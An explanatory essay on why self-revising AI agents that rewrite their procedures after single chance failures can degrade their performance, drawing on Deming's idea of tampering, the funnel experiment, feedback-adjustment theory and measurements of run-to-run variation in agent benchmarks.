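# When self-correcting AI agents mistake chance failures for faults

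## What does it mean for an AI agent to tamper with its own procedures?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. It reads a task, calls tools such as a browser or a database, checks the results and continues until it judges the task finished. Many agents now also edit their own instructions between tasks, usually after something has gone wrong. Suppose an agent sends invoices for a small company. Its billing tool fails one time in ten because the connection times out at random, regardless of the invoice, the customer or anything the agent did. After one such failure, the agent reviews the run, concludes that the billing tool is unreliable, and writes itself a permanent rule never to use the tool again and to fill in the web form instead.

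The billing tool worked nine times in ten before the failure and still does. If the web form works only eight times in ten, switching to it doubles the agent's failure rate. If the form happens to work more often than the tool, the rule helps, but only by luck, since one timeout carried no information about the form. Either way, the rule will tend to stay, because an agent that never calls the billing tool never collects the runs that could reveal the mistake. The chance of twenty invoices in a row without a timeout is 0.9 to the twentieth power, about 12 percent, so an agent that writes a rule after any single failure has an 88 percent chance of having written one by the twentieth invoice.

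The American statistician W. Edwards Deming had a name for this error in factories and offices: tampering. He meant adjusting a process that is running as it always runs, in answer to a result that chance produced. The word implies no intent here, and no sabotage. The invoice agent is doing what its designers built it to do, which is to change something after a failure. (Writers on AI safety also speak of tampering when a system interferes with its own reward signal or with its overseers. That is a separate subject.)

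### What an agent can edit, and how

The harness is what engineers call everything around the language model: prompts, tools, checks, memory and control code. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes it as control code that chooses what information reaches the model at each point, sets which tools are available, trims long conversations, and decides whether a task is done. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) summarizes the relationship as agent = model + harness.

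Most of this is text or ordinary code, so a language model can rewrite it. In *HERA* (2026), a system meant to make agents abstain more reliably, the optimizer may add, remove or revise prompts, memory management, tools, skills (stored routines for frequent jobs), control logic and the settings of sub-agents. It may not change the task specifications, the scoring rules or the budget for each run. An invoice agent under the same restrictions could change how it sends an invoice, but not the definition of a sent invoice.

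How much damage a wrong edit can do depends on what the agent edits. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the editable parts by depth: first memory, skills, tools and context, then the architecture that organizes the work, then the model's own parameters. Deeper edits can influence more decisions and are harder to trace or undo. The invoice agent's rule sits in memory, where somebody can find it and delete it. If the agent had instead patched its code to remove the billing tool from its list of tools, the same bad inference would be much harder to spot. Agents do now patch their own code. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) traces the development from automated prompt tuning to agents that diagnose their recurring failures and patch the code that runs them.

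The process as a whole is a revision loop, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The agent works on a task with its current procedures and leaves a trace, a record of what it did and what came back.
2. Some check supplies feedback. The invoice went out, or it did not.
3. A model reads the trace and the feedback and proposes an edit. It may be the same model that did the work or a separate one.
4. A person or a program accepts the edit or rejects it.
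5. The next task runs with whatever edits survived, and the loop starts again.

Zhou and colleagues write the third step as a function, Ã(t+1) = U(A(t), τ(t), f(t)), where A(t) is the agent in round t, τ(t) the trace, f(t) the feedback and Ã(t+1) the proposed new agent. The formula has no term for whether the feedback was due to chance, so any protection against chance has to come from how much evidence goes into U or from the later decision to accept or reject the proposal. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the system runs a set of tasks and groups the traces into patterns of failure before the model proposes limited edits. It merges the accepted edits and logs the rejected ones, while the model's weights and the evaluator stay fixed throughout. The invoice agent proposed its edit from one trace and had no acceptance step. Zhou and colleagues point out that adopting an edit early makes use of fresh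 feedback but risks relying on incomplete evidence, while waiting allows broader validation but delays any benefit.

The idea is only a few years old. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent write a short reflection after each failed attempt, store it in memory and try the same task again. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended this across tasks by having a model compare successes with failures, then add, edit and vote on general rules. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) turned runs that an evaluator model had judged successful into reusable routines. All three produce what can be called lessons, meaning text that a model writes from past runs and an agent reads in later ones.

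These early systems mostly worked where chance played a small part. Zhao and colleagues state that they deal only with deterministic environments, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result, though the model's own output can still vary from try to try. Shinn and colleagues tested comparison agents on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. These agents tried again without any reflection, with the model set to vary its output, and did not solve any question they had failed the first time. So bad luck was not the trouble on those questions, and a reflection had a real fault to address. A loop that worked well under those conditions may work badly with a tool that times out at random.

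### Common and special causes

The statistical side of the problem dates back about a century, to Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories who wanted to know how much a manufactured product could vary before anyone should look for a fault. Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, starts with handwriting. If you write the letter *a* several times and try to make every copy the same, the copies will still differ. The paper and pencil lead are uneven, and many other small influences act on the hand, most of which nobody could name. Shewhart called unknown causes like these chance causes. Yet the letters stay recognizably yours because they vary within a certain range. Shewhart built on this regularity, calling a phenomenon controlled when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future. Such a process is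 now more commonly called stable, meaning that its average and spread are predictable because only chance causes are at work.

Other causes are not part of the ordinary scatter. Shewhart called them assignable, and his working assumption was that people can find and remove them. In *Statistical Process Control*, Mohammed repeats the handwriting exercise with seven letters written with the usual hand and then one with the left. The last letter is obviously different because it was written with the other hand. Deming popularized the names used today, which are common causes for the ordinary scatter and special causes for the assignable ones.

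For the invoice agent, the scattered timeouts are common-cause variation. Suppose instead that the billing company changed its login procedure on Tuesday morning and every call since then has failed. That would be a special cause, and the agent should change how it works. But the first failed call on Tuesday may look exactly like any other timeout.

Shewhart thought that theory could not settle whether the distinction is more than a choice of words, and that the evidence had to come from practice. In one of his cases, engineers were studying a cheaper material for electrical insulation. They took 204 measurements of its resistance, averaged them in groups of four, and compared the averages with limits based on earlier experience. Several averages fell outside the limits. The engineers looked for causes, found several, and removed them. When they measured again, every average fell inside.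 Because the work was important, they kept searching for a long time, but found nothing more. This is only one case, and the inventor of the method picked it, but it covers both halves of the claim that a search will find causes when averages fall outside the limits and not when they all fall inside.

Deming's idea of tampering follows from this distinction. Reshef's university course notes, *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, collect Deming's definitions of the term. A broad one is "action on the system without action on the fundamental cause of the trouble." Another, closer to the case of the invoice agent, is adjusting a stable process in response to a faulty item. Adjusting a stable process because one result came out unusually well is also tampering, so an agent that turns a single lucky success into a standing routine makes the same error as one that writes a ban after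 a single unlucky failure.

Deming held that adjusting a process in response to a chance failure makes its output worse than leaving it alone. This is right for a machine with a dial, given the kind of corrections he had in mind, which he demonstrated by dropping marbles through a funnel. It seems too strong as a general claim about agents, because an agent that swaps one tool for another could happen to pick a better one. But a chance failure gives the agent no reason to expect the new tool to be better.

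### Two ways to be wrong

Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, lists two mistakes a worker can make. The first is to adjust the machine when it would be better to leave it alone, which treats chance as a special cause. The second is to leave the machine alone when it needs adjusting, which treats a special cause as chance. Tampering is the first mistake. A worker could avoid it by never adjusting the machine, but would then make the second mistake whenever the machine needed adjusting.

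Shraim (2018), in *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, notes that reducing one of these mistakes makes the other worse. Suppose the invoice agent now waits for two timeouts in a row before writing a rule, instead of reacting to any timeout. While the billing tool is healthy and timeouts are independent of each other, the agent writes an unjustified rule once in every 110 invoices on average, instead of once in every 10. But if the tool deteriorates and fails half the time, the agent takes six invoices on average to react, instead of two. Waiting for a second timeout therefore makes the agent less likely to react to chance, but also keeps it using a broken tool for longer. Looking at more evidence before each decision can reduce both mistakes at once, but collecting that evidence takes more runs, during which the agent may be using a broken tool.

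So no setting removes both mistakes, and the sensible aim is a tolerable balance between them. Deming claims that Shewhart's control limits, the bounds outside which a result counts as a sign of a special cause, minimize the combined loss from the two. Mohammed describes placing the limits as a judgement, which has to weigh the consequences of searching for a special cause that isn't there against those of overlooking one that is. The right balance presumably differs between an agent that sends reminders and one that moves money.

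One of Deming's examples closely resembles an agent that writes lessons from its failures. A trucking company sent a driver a letter after every mistake, such as picking up nine cartons and signing for ten. The letter was the same whether it was the driver's first mistake of the year or the fifteenth. The company had 150 drivers and 617 recorded mistakes, about four each. Deming calculated that chance alone was unlikely to explain twelve or more mistakes by one driver. Seven drivers had that many, and together they accounted for 18 percent of the mistakes. In its letters, the company blamed the large majority of drivers for faults of the system they worked in.

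Deming advised the managers to find out, before criticizing the seven drivers, whether they had unusually difficult routes or unusually high mileage, and they did. A result outside the limits is a reason to investigate, but it does not identify the cause, so an agent that records the first explanation it comes up with can be wrong even when a special cause exists. A model can also write a much more careful lesson than the invoice agent did, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did in *Lessons from Luck* (2026) when it attributed a single failure to "expected variance".

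### A chance failure is still a failure

The timeout still left a customer waiting for an invoice, and the agent should send it again. Resending it is not tampering, because it repairs one result and leaves the procedure as it was. Zhou and colleagues make a similar distinction for coding agents between fixing the program the agent is working on and changing the agent itself.

But a process that fails one time in ten may not be good enough, even if it is stable. Deming thought Shewhart's phrase "chance causes" led readers to conclude, wrongly, that common-cause failures are nobody's problem. He wrote that a worker at a stable machine should leave the remaining variation to chance, but that management "must not". In his experience, most trouble came from the system rather than from special causes. He gave 85 percent as a rough indication of the system's share.

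His example is a small shoe manufacturer whose operators spent much of their time rethreading their sewing machines. The owner blamed inexperience and carelessness, but every machine and every operator had the same trouble, so the cause had to be something they all shared. A few tests pointed to the thread, which the owner had been buying at bargain prices, and better thread ended the problem. No operator could have found the cause by reacting to the latest snapped thread, and taking extra care at one machine would not have helped.

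The equivalent for the invoice agent might be to retry automatically after a timeout. If timeouts are independent, one retry cuts the failure rate from 10 percent to 1 percent. That is far better than banning the tool, and it draws on a different kind of evidence. The University of Alberta's *Some Basics About Variation* advises that with common causes all the data are relevant, including the uneventful months, and not only the latest or worst figure. For the agent, this means using the full record of invoices, including those processed without a timeout.

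The retry needs a test too. A timeout sometimes means that the invoice went out and only the confirmation got lost, in which case a retry bills the customer twice. Running the old and new procedures on enough invoices, and counting duplicates as well as failures, would show how often that happens, which reasoning about one failed run is unlikely to reveal.

In Deming's factory, the worker ran the machine and left it alone unless a chart gave a signal, while the managers, who saw the results of every machine, changed the system. A self-revising agent does both jobs. If its attempt to send an invoice fails, it can redesign how all invoices go out a minute later, while the failed run is still the most recent thing in its context.

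## Why does correcting every error make a stable process worse?

Deming's funnel experiment uses a funnel on a stand, a marble, and a sheet of paper marked with a target. You drop the marble through the funnel, mark where it stops, and repeat. Even if nobody moves the funnel, the marks scatter around the target, because the marble rattles on its way down and rolls a little after it lands. Deming used the experiment to show what happens when people move the funnel after every drop to try to get closer. He credited the idea to Lloyd Nelson, the director of statistical methods at Nashua Corporation, according to Georgantzas and Orsini in *Tampering Dynamics*.

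### The four rules

The funnel starts directly over the target, and one of four rules decides where it goes after each drop:

1. Leave it where it is.
2. Move it from its current position by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction.
3. Put it back over the target, then move it by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction.
4. Move it directly over the spot where the marble last came to rest.

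Many people would follow Rule 2 without being told to. In *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, Olsen (2007) describes teaching it to MBA students with a toy dart gun. A volunteer fires at a vertical line on the blackboard, and the class says where to aim next. If the first dart lands to the right, some students say to aim left, and usually someone who has done rifle shooting disagrees.

Rule 4 has everyday versions. Olsen mentions a machine operator who matches each unit (for example, its color) to the previous one rather than to the original standard. Georgantzas and Orsini give two more examples: the children's game in which each player whispers a story to the next, and a firm where each new employee trains the one after. An agent that rewrites its notes using only its previous notes, never the original record, would be doing something similar.

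To work out what each rule does, it is enough to follow the misses in one direction, say left to right. Let p(k) be the funnel's distance from the target at drop k, and e(k) the part of the miss that is due to chance. The marble comes to rest at

z(k) = p(k) + e(k).

The chance errors average zero, have variance s² and are independent of each other. As long as the marks are centered on the target, their variance equals the average squared miss.

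Under rule 1, p(k) is always zero, so the variance is s².

Under rule 2, the new position is p(k+1) = p(k) − z(k) = −e(k). The old position cancels out, so the funnel is off target by the last chance error, in the opposite direction. The next drop comes to rest at e(k+1) − e(k). The variances of independent errors add even when the errors are subtracted, so the variance of the resting point is 2s², and a typical miss is about 41 percent larger than if the funnel had stayed over the target. The correction would be right if the next drop repeated the last error, but each drop has its own chance error.

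Under rule 3, p(k+1) = −z(k), so the next drop comes to rest at e(k+1) − z(k), which is a new error plus the previous miss with its sign flipped. The variance is s² on the first drop, 2s² on the second and ks² on drop k. The marks swing from one side of the target to the other, and the swings tend to get wider.

Rule 4 gives e(k+1) + z(k), the same sum without the sign flip, so the variance is also ks². The marks wander off in a random walk. By the hundredth drop, a typical miss under either rule is ten times as large as it would be if nobody had moved the funnel.

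The Rosetta Code programming exercise *Deming's funnel* applies all four rules to the same list of 100 chance errors. The left-to-right standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) are 0.72, 1.04, 7.99 and 1.59 for rules 1 to 4. Rule 2's variance is 2.1 times rule 1's in this direction and 1.9 times in the other, close to the predicted doubling. Rule 4's standard deviation understates the harm because it measures spread around the marks' own average, which had moved 3.1 units away from the target.

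### Correcting part of each error

Nobody has to correct the whole miss. Suppose you move the funnel by a fraction g of it, so that g = 1 is rule 2 and g = 0 is rule 1. Then

p(k+1) = p(k) − g·z(k) = (1 − g)·p(k) − g·e(k).

After enough drops, the variance of the funnel's position settles at some value P, which must satisfy P = (1 − g)²P + g²s². Solving this gives P = gs²/(2 − g). Each drop then adds its own chance error, so the variance of the marks is

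s² + gs²/(2 − g) = 2s²/(2 − g).

With g = 0.2, the variance is 1.11s², about 11 percent more than leaving the funnel alone. Correcting half of each miss raises it by 33 percent, and correcting all of it raises it by 100 percent. Overcorrecting with g = 1.5 raises the variance to 4s², and with g at 2 or above it grows without limit.

Correcting only a small fraction of each error adds little variance, because the funnel's position then depends on many past errors, each with a small weight, and chance errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. But the variance never falls below s², so if the process is stable and already on target, the best fraction is zero.

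Correcting every error makes Deming's funnel worse because it starts on target. Suppose somebody had set it up 3s to the right. Leaving it alone would give an average squared miss of 9s² + s² = 10s², while even rule 2 would bring this down to 2s² after one drop. The statistician Frank Grubbs worked out a better method, known as the harmonic rule, which corrects all of the first miss, half of the second, a third of the third, and so on. After n corrections, the funnel is off target only by the average of n chance errors, so the average squared miss is s²(1 + 1/n), or 1.1s² after ten. Georgantzas and Orsini note that Deming acknowledged Grubbs's work on reaching the target. The funnel experiment is therefore an argument against continuing to correct once the aim is right, and somebody who has just set up a machine cannot yet know whether it is.

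### When the process drifts

MacGregor (1990) objected more broadly in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*. He accepted that active control increases variance in some situations, but argued that these situations do not often occur in the continuous process industries, which include much chemical production. Engineers there had adjusted their processes for decades with excellent results.

Correction can help when a process drifts, meaning that its conditions or average performance change lastingly. If the table under the funnel is slowly tilting, a miss to the right is partly chance and partly tilt, and the tilt will still be there on the next drop. Deming would probably have agreed that this happens. *Feedforward Control and Process Improvement for Some Time Series Disturbance Models* (Shi, 2012) quotes him as writing that no process is "steady and unwavering" except in artificial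 demonstrations with random numbers.

How much of each miss should you correct, then? The standard answer is in Box and Luceño (1997), *Statistical control by monitoring and feedback adjustment*, whose method Shi sets out. They use a model in which the disturbance is a random walk with independent noise on top. In the funnel's terms, the spot under the funnel shifts between drops by a small random amount w(k), with variance qs², and the shifts accumulate. Let m(k) be the total offset, meaning the funnel's position plus all the drift so far. Then

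m(k+1) = (1 − g)·m(k) − g·e(k) + w(k).

The same steps as before give the long-run variance of the marks:

V = s²(2g + q) / (g(2 − g)).

When q = 0, this reduces to the earlier result. With any drift (q > 0), the fraction g that minimizes V is the positive solution of g² + qg − q = 0.

If q = 0.05, a typical shift between drops is a bit over a fifth of a typical chance error. The best fraction of each miss to correct is 0.2, which gives a variance of 1.25s². Correcting every miss in full gives 2.05s², which is 64 percent higher. If nobody corrects anything, the variance is s²(1 + 0.05k) after k shifts. It reaches 1.25s² after five shifts, 2.05s² after 21 and 6s² after 100, and keeps growing.

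Long-run variance of the marks, in multiples of s²:

| Fraction of each miss corrected | No drift | Drift variance 0.05s² per drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | grows without limit |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| 1.5 | 4.00 | 4.07 |

The best fraction depends only on q, the size of the drift relative to the noise. It can be read as the share of a surprise that you should expect to last. If the drift per drop is as large as the noise (q = 1), the best fraction is only 0.62, and it approaches 1 only when the noise is negligible compared with the drift. Shi, following Box and Luceño, gives 0.2 to 0.4 as the usual range for industrial series.

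If that range is typical, MacGregor is right that many processes need regular correction, and Deming is right that correcting every miss in full is a bad way to do it. The table also suggests that, for a machine with a dial, correcting a fifth of each miss is a good choice when you don't know whether the process drifts. Doing so increases the variance by 11 percent if there is no drift, and keeps it from growing without limit if there is.

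Correcting a fifth of each miss works less well after a sudden jump, because it takes about three drops to close half of the gap. In the earlier example, the billing company's change to its login procedure on Tuesday is a jump of this kind. A break that clear may justify reacting at once.

Correction also leaves the cause of the drift in place. *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) draws on experience with a polymer process at General Electric to describe an approach that combines correction with a search for causes. Feedback compensates for the variation that engineers can predict, and they monitor the whole system for unexpected root causes that they can remove. *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control* (Kramer and Box, 1992) uses simple examples to show that the best scheme depends on the kind of disturbance, how the process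 responds to adjustment, and the costs.

### Leaving small errors alone

The calculations so far leave out the work of moving the funnel, which often matters because somebody may have to stop a machine to reset it. One way to reduce this work is to correct a smaller fraction of each error. In the drifting example, lowering g from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the variance of the marks by only 5 percent and cuts the variance of the adjustments by about three quarters. But this still means adjusting after every drop, so it doesn't help if every adjustment takes the same work, however small it is.

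George Box and Gwilym Jenkins solved that problem in 1963 with what is now usually called a dead band. *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy* (Del Castillo and Göb, 2019) describes how it works. You draw two lines, one on each side of the target and equally far from it. After each result, you forecast where the next one will fall if you change nothing. As long as the forecast stays between the lines, you leave the process alone. When it crosses a line, you adjust to cancel the whole predicted deviation from the target. The lines look like those on a control chart, but you set their distance from the target by weighing the cost of adjusting against the cost of being off target. Some diabetes treatments similarly give insulin only when blood glucose goes beyond a set level.

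The band applies to the forecast rather than to each miss, so a single large miss may not trigger an adjustment. For the drifting process above, the best forecast is 20 percent of the latest miss plus 80 percent of the previous forecast. Suppose the band extends s on either side of zero and the forecast starts at zero. A miss of 3s, which would alarm most people, moves the forecast only to 0.6s, so you don't move the funnel. If the next miss is also 3s, the forecast rises to 1.08s and you move the funnel by that much. If the next marble hits the target instead, the forecast falls to 0.48s and the funnel stays where it is.

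Del Castillo and Göb also report two later results that seem relevant to agents. Crowder (1992) found that in a production run of fixed length, the lines should move apart as the end approaches, because a late adjustment has less time to recover its cost. By the same reasoning, an agent with twenty invoices left has less to gain from rewriting its procedures than one with twenty thousand. Jensen and Vardeman (1993) found that a dead band is also the best policy when adjustments are free but inaccurate, as when somebody means to move the funnel by 2 cm and moves it by 2.3.

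If each adjustment differs from its intended size by a random amount with variance 0.05s², that error enters the equation for m(k+1) in the same place as the drift term w(k), so inaccurate adjustments add drift to a process that had none. Correcting a fifth of each miss on a perfectly stable process then gives a variance of 1.25s², compared with 1.11s² if the adjustments were accurate and s² if the funnel were left alone.

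### When the adjustment is a text edit

An agent that edits its own instructions has, if anything, less control over the result than a person moving a funnel with an unsteady hand. In *Process Improvement by Feedback Adjustment Methods*, Triantafyllopoulos, Stillman and Harris list three common assumptions behind feedback methods: there is only one thing to adjust, each change takes full effect before the next observation, and the size of its effect is known. They argue that these assumptions must be relaxed even for modern manufacturing.

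Agents break all three assumptions. The invoice agent can edit its prompt, its memory or its tools. A rule about overseas customers does nothing until the next overseas invoice, which may be weeks away. The effect of a rule like "never use the billing tool" on the failure rate depends on how well the web form works, which the agent may never have measured.

If a move has b times its intended effect, an attempt to correct a fraction g of the miss really corrects g·b. An agent that edits its instructions after a failure usually can't know b, or even its sign. Someone who tries to correct the whole miss with a dial that is one and a half times as strong as they think gets a variance of 4s². If the dial is more than twice as strong, the variance grows without limit. The same happens if the dial turns the wrong way, however small the fraction they try to correct.

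There is also no obvious way to make a fifth of a text edit. A model could write "prefer the web form" instead of "always use the web form", but nobody can say what fraction of the correction that is. Sending a fifth of the invoices through the form might be the nearest equivalent, and it would at least keep producing evidence about both routes.

A funnel move can also be exactly reversed. Under rule 2, each correction cancels the one before, so the funnel's position depends only on the latest chance error. A program can delete a rule and restore the old text, but the next failure doesn't cause it to do so. If the web form fails next, the agent is more likely to add a rule about web forms than to remove the ban on the billing tool. In a loop that only adds rules, every rule prompted by a chance error stays in the instructions.

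Dead bands also have to be adapted to tasks that either succeed or fail. A marble can miss by a little or a lot, but an invoice either goes out or doesn't, so there are no small failures for the agent to ignore. The agent would have to apply the band to a running estimate of the failure rate and give the latest result little weight. With a weight of 0.2, one failure raises an estimate of 10 percent to 28 percent. With a weight of 0.02, the estimate rises only to 11.8 percent.

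The largest difference is probably that an agent's success rate has a ceiling. Under rule 2 the marks scatter more widely but stay centered on the target. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points but can lose up to 90, so bad edits may lower its average as well as make its results less predictable.

Some invented numbers show how this could add up. Suppose that an agent fails on 10 percent of its tasks, purely by chance, and writes one useless rule after every failure. Each rule adds 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate, perhaps because it takes up space in the prompt or sends the odd task down a worse route. Each task then multiplies the expected failure rate by 1.0005, and after 1,000 tasks the expected rate is

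10% × 1.0005¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 16.5%.

By then the agent has on average about 130 useless rules. If failures had stayed at 10 percent, it would have written about 100 rules and ended with a 15 percent failure rate. Compounding adds the other 1.5 percentage points, because the rules cause failures and the failures lead to more rules. After another 1,000 tasks, the expected failure rate would be about 27 percent.

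The result depends heavily on the assumption that every useless rule does a little harm. If each rule were instead as likely to lower the failure rate by 0.05 points as to raise it, the expected rate would stay at 10 percent, and after a hundred rules a typical agent would be only about half a point above or below it. This is closer to the funnel under rule 4, where the spread grows but the average stays the same. Finding out which assumption is more accurate would require measuring real agents, and the answer could differ between an agent whose instructions people have carefully tuned and one that started with a rough draft.

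Deming's funnel starts in the best possible position, so random moves can only make it worse. An agent's first instructions are rarely the best possible, so even an edit made in response to a chance failure might improve them. If the good edits are then kept and the bad ones discarded, random changes become a way to search for better procedures, much as mutation does in evolution. But selection can only work on effects large enough to measure. To detect that a single rule raises the failure rate from 10 to 10.05 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, the agent would need more than five million tasks with the rule and as many without it.

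## How much of an agent's failure is chance, and how can one tell?

The invoice agent's one-in-ten timeout rate is invented. Finding the real rate for an agent requires giving it the same task many times, keeping its procedures fixed, and counting how often the outcome changes. Several research groups did this in 2025 and 2026 with agents that do not revise themselves.

### Where the variation comes from

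Some of the randomness in an agent's behavior is deliberate. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, it computes a probability for each possible next token, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same request should always get the same answer.

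Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different answers to the same question. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, put each question to GPT-4o models 100 times at that setting and still got inconsistent answers. One reason is that computers round numbers, so a sum can change slightly with the order of the additions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that these small differences can change which token comes next when the top candidates are close in probability.

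The chips themselves are consistent. In a test in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a graphics chip multiplied the same two tables of numbers a thousand times and got identical results. But a server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the arithmetic, which can change the result. According to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, answers are inconsistent mainly because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size. So an agent's answer can depend on how many other people are using the same server. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9 percent across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size.

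Some services also ignore the temperature setting. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses the failures of a support assistant at Argonne National Laboratory. In one step, a model set to temperature 0 expands each user question into several searches. Two identical runs produced different searches for all 78 questions tested, and the differences changed the final diagnosis in 16 percent of cases.

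Small differences matter more for an agent than for a chatbot because every later step builds on them. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, tried to make the same change to the web software Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code." The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded. Anyone who saw only the failed run could write a sensible-looking rule about searching whole directories, but even both runs together can't show whether the rule is a good one.

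Other variation comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow or unstable services, limits on how many requests an agent may send, and the rules for retrying and giving up. The researchers allowed 120 seconds per question and counted a timeout as a wrong answer, so a slow search service could turn a right answer into a failure. Sometimes the task won't run at all. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of a benchmark's 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble.

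The grader, which is often another language model, can also vary by chance. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, measures this effect separately. Across three complete reruns, the standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When the same recorded runs were graded three times, it was 0.95 and 0.79 points, respectively. Three repeats are too few for a precise comparison, but regrading the same runs seems to add about as much variation as rerunning the agent.

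Graders can also be wrong in the same way every time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some have tests that require details missing from the instructions, so a correct solution fails on every attempt, and the failure is neither chance nor the agent's fault.

### How much the same agent varies

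Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted every problem ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. For each combination, the best and worst of its ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread.

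The differences are only a few points because these are averages over 500 problems, where good luck on one mostly cancels bad luck on another. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) reports a similarly steady average for a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on engineering tasks, with a 95 percent interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for run-to-run variation. Individual results can change a great deal while the average stays steady. When Jiang and colleagues reran an unchanged assistant, 27 of 188 individual results changed, but the overall rate they were tracking moved by only 1.6 points. An agent that revises itself after a failure is reacting to one such individual result.

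Bjarnason and colleagues also report how often an agent solves a problem at least once in five attempts, and how often it solves it every time. In one of the harnesses, the model DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4 percent. It solved 52.9 percent of the problems at least once and 15.5 percent every time, which leaves 37.4 percent that it solved in some attempts and failed in others.

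These figures also give a rough estimate of how much failure is chance. The model failed 65.6 percent of its attempts, and it failed all five attempts on 47.1 percent of the problems. So about 28 percent of its failures were on problems it solved in at least one of the other four attempts. For Devstral-2, a stronger model that succeeded 63.5 percent of the time, the share was about 35 percent.

Time limits can make the variation larger. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents between 5 and 20 minutes for each of four scientific tasks and ran every set-up five times. In 42 percent of the set-ups, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. This share ranged from 18 percent on the task that was easiest to finish to 72 percent on the hardest. Among runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, 53.9 percent of the variance in scores came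 from differences between repeated runs of the same set-up, and the rest came from differences between set-ups.

Mustahsan and colleagues instead compared repetition with differences between tasks. They ran agents 64 times on each question and calculated the intraclass correlation,

ICC = B / (B + W),

where B is the variance of the success rate between tasks and W is the variance between runs of the same task. On the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the ICC was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, both with web search. They conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent. But their figures imply that W more than doubled, from about 0.044 to 0.094. GPT-4o's results hardly varied because it nearly always failed. GPT-5's ICC is higher because it does well on some of the questions and badly on others, which makes B much larger.

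For an agent deciding whether to revise itself, a more useful number is the chance that a failed task would succeed if the agent simply tried again. If a task succeeds with probability p, the chance of a failure followed by a success is p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) over all tasks is W, so

chance that a rerun succeeds after a failure = W / (overall failure rate).

The table's last column shows the formula's results for the figures from Mustahsan and colleagues. FRAMES is a set of questions that require several documents to answer.

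| Agent and questions | Success rate | ICC | Failures that would succeed on one rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 5% |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 3 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 17% |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 1 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, FRAMES | 66.4% | 0.69 | 21% |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.50 | 39% |

In all five rows, most failures would have happened again, so an agent that dismissed every failure as bad luck would be wrong more often than right, at least on tasks like these. But the share of failures due to chance varied widely, from 11 to 39 percent among the eight agents that answered the FRAMES questions. The three most accurate agents had the three highest shares. This makes sense because an agent that can do most of its tasks has fewer failures on tasks that are beyond it. If the pattern holds, chance will account for a larger share of the remaining failures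 as agents improve. The evidence is thin, though, since it comes from 50 questions and models from 2025.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task and temperature 0 wherever the provider allowed it. They scored each task by (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's chance of success. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so the invoice agent, with p = 0.9, would score 0.64. The researchers found only modest consistency throughout, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

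### Replaying a failed task

These averages don't show which of an agent's failures were chance. To find out, the agent can replay the task, running it again from the same starting point with the same procedures. A program can often set this up by restoring the agent's files and database and giving it exactly the same request. Most factories can't do this, because once a machine has spoiled a part, the next one comes from a different piece of metal. Shewhart and Deming therefore had to work from a series of items that were never quite alike.

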